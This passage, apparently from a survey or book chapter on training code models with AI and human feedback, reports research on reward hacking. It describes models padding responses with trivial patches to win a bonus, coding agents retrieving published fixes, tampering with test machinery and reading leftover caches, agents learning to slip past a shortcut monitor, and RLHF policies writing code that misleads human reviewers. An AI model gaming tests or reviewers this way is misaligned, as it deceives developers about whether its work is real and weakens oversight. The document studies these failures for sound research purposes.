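The clearest case of reward hacking in the Copilot work came from a rule the developers wrote by hand. They wanted the model to suggest several related patches at once, because the editor can store the later ones and show them without calling the model again. Early versions mostly stopped after one patch, so they tried adding a bonus to the judge's grade.

In one version, a response with an acceptable format and a grade of at least 0.7 from the judge gained 0.1 if it had two patches and 0.2 if it had three or more. A response with a single patch lost 0.1, however good it was. A three-patch response graded 0.7 would therefore score 0.9, higher than a single-patch response graded 0.9, which would score 0.8. Another version first raised the judge's grade to the fourth power, to favour the best responses more strongly, and then applied smaller adjustments of 0.05, 0.1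 and −0.03.

Gong and colleagues compared nine candidate models trained with variations of the bonus and nine trained without it. A language model judged their suggestions in the recorded editing situations, and the table gives each group's median.

| Measure | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per response | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Responses with format errors | 0.73% | 0.56% |
| Suggestions judged acceptable | 30.7% | 34.4% |
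| Suggestions judged unwanted | 21.6% | 23.0% |
| Ratio of acceptable to unwanted | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The bonus raised the number of patches, but some of the extra ones were meaningless, such as trivial comments. Adding a comment as a second patch turned a deduction of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.1, which increased the total reward unless the comment lowered the judge's grade by 0.2 or more, or took it below 0.7.

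The bonus models made unwanted suggestions slightly less often, which doesn't fit a simple decline in quality. They may have stayed silent more often, since silence avoided the deduction for a single patch. The groups also differed in other ways, and Gong and colleagues make no statistical claims about them or report how many comments were trivial.

The developers removed the bonus and let the judge decide how many patches were appropriate, along with other trade-offs that depend on context. That seems sensible, because a judge can assess whether a second patch is useful instead of just counting it. But the experiment is weak evidence that judges resist hacking. The bonus required a grade of at least 0.7, so the judge must have graded at least some of the padded responses that highly.

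Rules that only reject patches can also do harm. The researchers had 17 rules for a valid patch, 13 against serious faults and 4 against patches that work but are clumsily written, such as those that delete a line and then add it back unchanged. Among 12 checkpoints, those trained with only the 13 rules against serious faults generally completed more code correctly. With all 17 rules, part of the training may have gone toward avoiding a fault that programmers never see.

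### Results with Copilot's users

Microsoft released the work in two phases. The first new model replaced separate models for nearby and distant edits, and ran alongside the existing model for completing code at the cursor. The second replaced that completion model as well. In each phase, Gong and colleagues randomly assigned some users to the new system and others to the one then in use. The table shows the percentage change for users of the new system, with 95% confidence intervals.

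| Measure | First phase | Second phase, model only | Second phase, with editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | −2.6 ± 9.4 | +2.9 ± 7.5 | +4.4 ± 7.4 |
| Suggestions dismissed | +16.0 ± 19.1 | +12.2 ± 12.2 | −10.1 ± 9.9 |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | +2.9 ± 9.1 | −13.3 ± 7.5 | −3.3 ± 5.7 |
| Characters kept after 5 minutes | +1.3 ± 9.6 | −11.6 ± 7.8 | −2.4 ± 6.0 |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −6.8 ± 2.0 | −10.8 ± 1.6 | −11.0 ± 1.1 |

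In the first phase, the new system was clearly faster, and its responses had 59% fewer tokens. Nothing else in the table changed significantly, but the intervals are too wide to rule out real changes. Dismissals, for example, could have risen by as much as 35%.

The headline result of the second phase is a 10% fall in dismissals, with a p-value of 0.045. The researchers tested 12 measures, and this result is no longer significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in kept characters when they changed only the model remains significant after the correction, with p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0038. So, apart from its speed, the strongest evidence about the second model on its own is that programmers kept less of its code than they did of code from the two models it replaced.

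Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from the editor. Ignored suggestions could reappear in another form, and preventing this lowered dismissals by 22% with no change to the model. A developer who trained a policy on dismissals and changed the editor at the same time could easily attribute a drop in dismissals to the wrong change.

These trials compare whole systems, and none included a control group using a model trained without the judge's grades. Better evidence about the effect of the grades comes from a version of HumanEval in which the model fills gaps in existing programs and unit tests check the result. The reward did not use these tests. The fine-tuned model filled 54% of multi-line gaps correctly, compared with 66% after the first stage of reinforcement learning and 76% after the second. The share of single-line gaps filled correctly rose from 80% to 92%.

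A gain of 22 points on an independent benchmark suggests that training on the grades taught the policy to write more correct code, but some of the gain may have other causes. Reinforcement learning used new examples as well as a new reward, the researchers relaxed the veto rules before the second stage, and they used the benchmark to help choose which checkpoints to keep.

### Choosing a checkpoint

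Without a KL penalty, results depend heavily on when the developer stops training. Gong and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps and tested it on 19 editing situations that earlier models had handled badly. Where a checkpoint did well, they tested its neighbours as closely as every 10 steps. Even in the two runs that produced the released models, scores moved between 14 and 19 out of 19, often from one checkpoint to the next, and other runs were less stable. Both released models had the highest score in their run. Luck must account for part of those scores, because picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is.

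It was also uncertain how well offline scores predicted user behaviour. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 20 completed user trials, and none of the correlations they show was statistically significant after correction. In the most promising one, candidates with a higher ratio of acceptable to unwanted suggestions, as judged by a language model, tended to have fewer dismissals (rank correlation −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second). The ratio had almost no correlation with the number of characters users kept in the first phase, and a negative correlation in the second. The judged scores may identify annoying suggestions better than useful ones.

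Scores on another benchmark rose with the number of suggestions a candidate showed, and also with the number people dismissed. A policy selected on this benchmark might just interrupt people more.

User trials missed faults as well. Two candidates in the first phase met all the numerical criteria, including those from real users, but testers inside Microsoft then noticed misplaced insertions, duplicated code and too many suggestions. The 19 situations came out of this experience.

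### Hacking when the reward comes from tests

A test suite is also a set of fixed rules, and policies exploit it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares four sources of reward for coding agents (models that work on a project by running commands and editing files): tests, judges of web pages, users' reactions, and an agent that inspects a whole generated codebase.

The tests came from real changes to projects on GitHub, so the correct fix was often available online. The Qwen team reviewed the logs of an agent in training for shortcuts. In 4.3% of attempts the agent retrieved material from the published solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Most other suspicious behaviour didn't help the agent pass, so it was less of a danger in training even when it was more common. For instance, the agent interfered with the test machinery in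 8% of attempts, but only 41% of those passed.

The team then added a monitor to the training that checks each attempt's commands, network use and opened files against a list of known shortcuts. The algorithm penalises attempts that match. Periodically, another agent reads recent attempts and adds new shortcuts to the list. The table shows the percentage of issues the agent solved with and without the monitor. An attempt that passes the tests is clean if it doesn't trigger the monitor and hacked if it does, and the total includes both.

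| Benchmark | No monitor, all passes | No monitor, clean passes | Monitor, all passes | Monitor, clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 36.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 33.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

With the monitor, hacked passes fell on average from 28.6% to 0.6% and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor, because it passed more of them on every benchmark. During that agent's training, the pass rate stayed high while clean passes fell sharply towards the end. The agent over-optimised for the tests, which were its proxy reward, with no judge of quality.

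However, the agent learned not to trigger the same monitor that defines a clean pass. If it found a shortcut the monitor doesn't list, its passes would still look clean, so 0.6% is a lower bound on the remaining hacking. Checking a sample of clean passes by hand, or with a monitor not used in training, would show how much higher the true figure is.

Xiaomi's researchers reported the same kind of hacking by their own models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). One agent had to repair the testing tool pytest and instead installed a newer release to read the fix. Another looked up the maintainers' change in the history of a Django ticket. The researchers removed leftover files and later project history, blocked network access, and had a separate agent search for remaining leaks. It found many they had missed, and they repeated the cleaning until it could find no more. Confirmed hacking then stayed below 2%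 of attempts throughout the final run. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported a subtler case in 2026, in which its model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file.

These agents submitted working code, often the right code, that they hadn't worked out for themselves, rather than writing persuasive patches. A judge or expert reviewer reading only such a patch would probably approve it. Catching this kind of hacking requires a record of how the agent produced the patch.

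### Judges in the same reports

The Qwen team's work on web pages gives a more direct example of a policy exploiting a judge. Some of the team's judges graded a page from its source code, screenshots, or both, without operating the page. Policies trained on these judges wrote longer and longer code, which raised their grades. One would expect this from the preference for unused functions that the judges showed in fixed tests. To fix this, the team used a judge that clicks, scrolls and fills in forms in a real browser before grading. The policy trained on it scored higher on test tasks, and its code length stayed stable.

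A judge's rankings of models can also make it look more reliable than it is on individual pages. When the team used a detailed checklist to rank eight models on web tasks, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with people's. When comparing two pages, the judges matched people's verdicts only 34–41% of the time. Errors on single pages can cancel out in a model's average over 671 tasks, but reinforcement learning rewards each page separately.

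The Qwen team chose not to train a reward model on users' reactions. They argue that it would reduce varied and often unstated wishes to a fixed approximation, which a stronger policy would learn to exploit. Instead, they had a language model label users' replies as positive, neutral or negative and trained on the labels directly. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. They didn't train a reward model for comparison, so they haven't tested their argument against using one.

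They also found some support for Gong and colleagues' decision to keep the main judge's instructions short. At first, the agent that inspects whole codebases tended to read the code without running it and to approve plausible programs that didn't work. With better instructions, it picked the best of several programs on 67% of tasks, up from 58%. A longer version of the instructions, with more rules and prohibitions, lowered that share to 60%.

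Xiaomi's researchers ran a nearly controlled test of AI judgement. They trained a model on coding tasks with tests alone, and again with tests and a judge that ranks the passing patches and shifts credit towards the better ones. As in the gated rewards for reasoning, a failing patch gains nothing from the judge. With tests alone, the model increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks and added code for situations that might never arise, all of which can help a patch pass unknown tests. With the judge, it wrote smaller patches that stayed on task, and its pass rate kept rising for longer. The researchers describe only this one comparison and give no figures for the difference in quality, but it suggests that a judge can limit test hacking, even though the judge can itself be hacked.

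Live judging on this scale cost Xiaomi about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

### What company reports leave out

A company training a model for release usually changes several things at once. Microsoft ran reinforcement learning 208 times and tested 24 candidate models on users, but most candidates differed from one another in data, rewards and editor settings together. Gong and colleagues didn't vary the judge's strength, and they acknowledge that part of the improvement may reflect the judge model's abilities more than their training method. They also don't report a run with a trained reward model or with human graders, so their results can't show whether a live judge was the better choice.

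Companies also choose what to publish. Gong and colleagues are unusually open about failures, but Microsoft chose which models to release based on the same trials that supply their reported figures, which tends to inflate the apparent gains. Their comparison of offline scores with user behaviour omits four candidates whose trials they stopped early, mostly because the results were clearly bad. They don't name the judge, and the recorded editing sessions aren't public, so outsiders can't have another judge grade the same patches. Xiaomi is a partial exception because it released training environments, its training software, a log of the run and a small model on which others can repeat the method at lower cost.

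Gong and colleagues plot the judge's reward over all 3,280 training steps but give test results only for selected checkpoints. Microsoft saved the policy every 100 steps. If the company kept those checkpoints, testing them on the HumanEval gaps would show whether correctness ever fell while the judge's reward was rising.

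## Human feedback and AI feedback compared

Neither Repairity nor the Copilot work included a policy trained on human labels for comparison. A fair test would keep the outputs, reward model and training algorithm the same and change only who supplies the labels. Google researchers ran something close to this test in 2023, using summaries and chat answers instead of code.

### Direct comparisons

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used existing pairs of responses that people had labelled. The responses were summaries of Reddit posts, helpful chat answers and harmless chat answers. The researchers had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs, showing it each pair in both orders and averaging its verdicts. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model using REINFORCE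 with a value function and a KL penalty. People then ranked the trained models' summaries and helpful answers. For the harmlessness task, they judged separately whether each answer was harmless.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
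| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared a policy trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they chose the first 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant.

The reward models were less evenly matched than the policies. For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human labels 79% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels agreed 74% of the time. For helpful answers, the figures were 76% and 68%. Lee and colleagues also trained two reward models on different sets of AI labels, and people preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one. As in the later experiments on stories, a reward model's agreement with a fixed set of labels was a poor predictor of how well it would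 train a policy.

The tie between the policies depends partly on how the researchers chose them. For each policy, they took four checkpoints with high rewards, used a language model to judge which most often beat the starting model, and read a dozen outputs. This would have weeded out badly over-optimised checkpoints, so the result doesn't show which reward would fail sooner under longer training. The researchers also started the two reward models for summaries from different checkpoints, because this made each more accurate.

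A later comparison was less favourable to AI labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained policies with DPO on labels from either humans or GPT-4o. On Anthropic's chat data, the policy trained on human labels beat the fine-tuned starting model in 55.7% of comparisons. The policy trained on AI labels won 49.2%, so it was no better than the starting model. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, and if an AI judge favours policies trained on AI labels, the true gap is wider. The two studies used different labelling models, algorithms and measures, so it is hard to say why they disagree about chat.

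AI judges may also overstate how much a policy has improved. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language-model judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's in 57–62% of comparisons, while a majority of human annotators preferred them in 51%. The annotators differed from the judges mostly by declaring more ties. They preferred the original model in only 9% of cases, so both groups favored the trained policy overall.

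No one seems to have published a comparison of human and AI feedback for patches. The nearest work, *DPO-F+* (2025), tuned the explanations that accompany code repairs to suit developers. People evaluated the explanations for beginners' tasks, but only AI judges evaluated those for real software issues, because a human study of these would have needed many more qualified participants. A comparison on Repairity's scale looks feasible. If its reward model was indeed trained on about 1,550 pairs, experts could relabel them all in about 260 hours, at ten minutes per pair.

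The results on summaries and chat are weak evidence of how that experiment would turn out. The Google study used human preference both as one source of labels and as the final measure of quality. Whether a patch works doesn't depend on what reviewers think of it, so the accuracy of human labels matters as much as the accuracy of AI labels.

### What a reward based on human checking does to code

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a language model with RLHF changed people's ability to judge its programs. They used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore set the reward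 to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and to 0 otherwise.

The paper describes the training as RLHF, but the reward is based on executing code and uses no learned model or human labels. The reward's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's ratings. Full correctness correlated less well, at 0.49.

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, trained with PPO. Ten students with Python experience judged programs written by the model before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on tests they wrote, and earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate was 14 percentage points higher for the trained model's programs, although hardly any more of these were correct. They accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs, up from 29.6%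 before training, and 45.7% of all their verdicts on its programs were wrong, up from 31.3%.

Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained policy's programs than on the starting model's (p = 0.049). The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made faults harder to find by reading. The students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The starting model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the first test the student tried.

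As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a policy on all the tests. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. The narrow reward therefore seems to have caused most of the damage. They also used standard RLHF, with reward models fitted to human judgements, to train policies to answer reading-comprehension questions. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

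The programming result applies to any reward that, like a hurried review, checks only for obvious faults. A language-model judge that works this way could produce the same kind of policy. The result also makes expert review less reliable as an independent measure, because training can make patches harder to review even if the experts' verdicts were never used in training. Experts need enough time to go beyond a few simple checks, and they may misjudge the trained policy's patches much more often than ordinary ones.

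### How often reviewers miss bugs

Human reviewers also miss many bugs even when no model has been trained to get code past them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

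The procedure probably made the test harder for the models, because the contractors who inserted the bugs had to look for ones that a model sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because some did not know particular Python libraries. They note that other people could surely do better, but these reviewers came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data.

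CriticGPT also reviewed answers in that training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not code. When it reported a problem, people rechecked the answer using its critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors re-rated flawless answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, but a single human rater clearly misses some serious faults.

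Models also report bugs that don't exist. Contractors who used CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. The comments made no significant difference on hard contest problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct program from a pair without running either. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) studied programmers fixing bugs rather than judging fixes, and found that those without a language model's help solved more tasks correctly than those who had it.

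More recent models sometimes find a defect and approve the patch anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that look plausible but are wrong. At its high effort setting, Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had identified the defect. A reward based only on the final verdict would lose that information. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches that the study examined, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares, such as Django's named-tuple bug. A judge whose verdict differs from the test results may therefore still have found something worth fixing.

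### Cost and fresh labels

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, at 2023 prices. The gap is much wider for code. If people spent ten minutes on each patch, as in the APPS experiment, labelling 10,000 patches would take about 1,700 hours. It would take about 8,300 hours if they spent the 50 minutes that OpenAI's contractors needed for a full review. A language model could label the same patches for about $50 at the half cent per patch that Gerek and colleagues paid, plus the cost of a checklist for each issue.

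The people best able to judge a patch usually have other work to do on the project. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviews took longer when a tool showed reviewers model-written patches addressing their comments. Reviewers felt responsible for checking these patches as well as the original code. The delay disappeared when the tool collapsed the patches by default.

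Having more labels helps less than the price difference between human and AI labels suggests. At the 2023 prices, 10,000 human labels cost as much as about 110,000 AI labels. Under the rule that Aouad and colleagues found for best-of-n selection, eleven times as many labels raise the gain by only about 12% if the AI labels are as accurate as the human ones. If they are noticeably less accurate, that 12% could disappear.

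The low cost of AI feedback is important because it lets developers label the policy's new outputs repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues showed that people can do this during training, but labelling patches would take hundreds or thousands of hours of skilled work each round.

A live judge grades the policy's outputs during training, so its labels are always fresh. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries, people preferred the policy trained with a live judge to one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. The same small model supplied the judgements in both cases. The researchers suggest that the reward model had gone out of date or had lost information when it learned the judge's preferences. But the live judge graded summaries one at a time, whereas the reward model learned from pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh labels.

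### Consistency and knowledge of what developers want

People often disagree about which of two outputs is better. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that their annotators agreed with one another on 73–77% of pairs of summaries. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on 78%, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident. When the two summaries swapped places, PaLM 2 L still chose the one in the same position in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%.

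An AI judge's scores can correlate well with human scores and still exaggerate the differences between models. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, found that an AI judge's scores correlated with human scores better than the human evaluators' scores did with each other. However, the judge rated the best models too highly and the worst too harshly, and this wider spread strengthened the correlation. In training, a wider spread of rewards has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

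Developers working on the code have knowledge that a language-model judge or an outside reviewer may lack. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* used choices that developers made between two suggestions, some of them while editing their own files. The table shows how often the best of 13 judges matched those choices, excluding pairs where swapping the order of the suggestions changed the judge's choice. The last column shows how often the majority of a group of human annotators matched the developers' choices.

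| Task | Best judge | Majority of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% |
| Answering coding questions in chat | 67% | 70% |

The human figures come from only 30 examples per task, so the standard errors are about 7 to 9 percentage points. Only the difference for code completion is large enough to be fairly convincing. A majority vote is also less noisy than the single label developers usually pay for.

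The judges' priorities also differed from the developers' in consistent ways. When judging code completions, they gave too much weight to whether a suggestion worked and too little to whether it was clear. In chat, they preferred longer explanations, while people preferred shorter ones. A policy trained on those judgements would learn to explain too much, and more labels from the same judges wouldn't correct this.

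### Correlated and scattered errors

The low cost of AI labels makes fresh labels practical, but it also encourages developers to take every label from one judge. Suppose reviewers compare a working patch with a wrong one that comes with a confident explanation. If one human reviewer in ten always picks the wrong patch and the others always pick the working one, the working patch wins 90% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then scores it 2.2 points higher, and training favours it. If one AI judge supplies all the labels and the explanation always persuades it, the wrong patch wins every comparison and gets the higher score.

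If a language-model judge consistently makes a mistake when assessing patches, more labels from it would repeat that mistake, whereas each new batch from human reviewers would also include judgements from people who don't make it.

But a group of people protects well only if the weakness is uncommon. If six reviewers in ten fell for confident explanations, the wrong patch would lead by 0.4 points. Even one in ten can matter on an issue where no patch works. If the other nine choose at random, the confident patch wins 55% of comparisons and leads by 0.2 points. With a KL penalty of 0.1, that lead would make its odds about seven times higher at the optimum.

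The students in the APPS experiment evidently shared a weakness, because a policy trained to pass two simple tests misled nine of the ten. People working under the same time limit tend to take the same shortcuts. It seems to be unknown how much human reviewers' errors on real patches overlap, so the claim that these errors are scattered is based more on plausibility than on measurement.

#### Panels of AI judges

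Developers could try to imitate a group of people by using several AI judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces the errors that individual judges make but not those they all make. The benefit therefore depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between pairs of judges is φ, then k judges are worth about this many independent ones:

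effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which gives 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the correlation stayed at 0.39, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 effective votes. The items weren't code, so the figure for patches could be higher or lower.

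Choosing judges from different providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. The problem may also grow, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as they get more capable.

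*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. They did this most for models from their own provider or family. A judge from a different company than the policy's may therefore be less lenient towards it, even if a panel drawn from several companies still makes many of the same mistakes.

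#### Using people where they add most

Human labels can correct an AI judge if developers choose carefully which examples people label. Lee and colleagues simply combined the human and AI labels for summaries, and the resulting policy was no better than one trained on human labels alone. Xu and colleagues instead trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for pairs where its scores contradicted or barely supported the label. They used human labels for some of these pairs and retrained the reward model over several rounds.

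With human labels for 6% of the chat data, the reward model agreed with people 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. A policy trained on the reward model's labels beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, slightly more often than a policy trained entirely on human labels did. When the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs, the win rate was only 52.5%.

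This method finds labels that don't fit the overall pattern, so it is less suited to catching a judge's consistent errors. If GPT-4o always preferred confident explanations, the reward model would learn that preference and assign those labels high confidence. People would see few of the affected pairs, because they check less than 0.1% of the data from the end where the reward model is most certain. It would be safer to also have experts read some of the current policy's highest-scoring patches.

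Giving human reviewers a model's critique is another compromise, but it can make their errors more alike. McAleese and colleagues warn that model critics may remove some human biases but introduce "new consistent biases", which could make the labels worse for training. They measured the gain in bugs found, but they didn't measure this possible harm because they didn't train a policy on labels made with a critic's help.

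### Shared risks and risks specific to AI labels

Human and AI labels are both normally used to train a reward model, so either can lead to the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Pairwise labels from either source also cannot record that both patches are wrong.

The Google experiment contains small examples of these problems with both human and AI labels. Policies trained on either kind of label learned to add stray full stops and spaces to the ends of their summaries, and the researchers removed these characters before people compared the summaries. Both policies also wrote longer summaries, averaging 161 characters with human labels and 164 with AI labels, compared with 132 for the starting model. Adjusting for length removed more than half of each policy's lead. On another dataset, neither policy improved meaningfully after Lee and colleagues made this adjustment.

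AI labels add the risk that one model's mistake affects the whole dataset, and that the policy shares the mistake because the two models are related. A judge may also limit the improvement of a policy that has become more accurate than it is, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges underestimated models more accurate than themselves. Human reviewers could also limit a very capable policy, but their errors don't come from training similar to the policy's.

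Language models are also cheap enough to use at every later stage. An AI judge may label the patches, help choose the checkpoint and then measure the final improvement. If the same error affects all three steps, the reported results will improve along with the reward, even if the patches are no better. Google's researchers used a language model for the first two steps but had people make the final comparison. For patches, held-out tests and unhurried expert review can provide the final evaluation if the developers haven't already used them to choose the policy.
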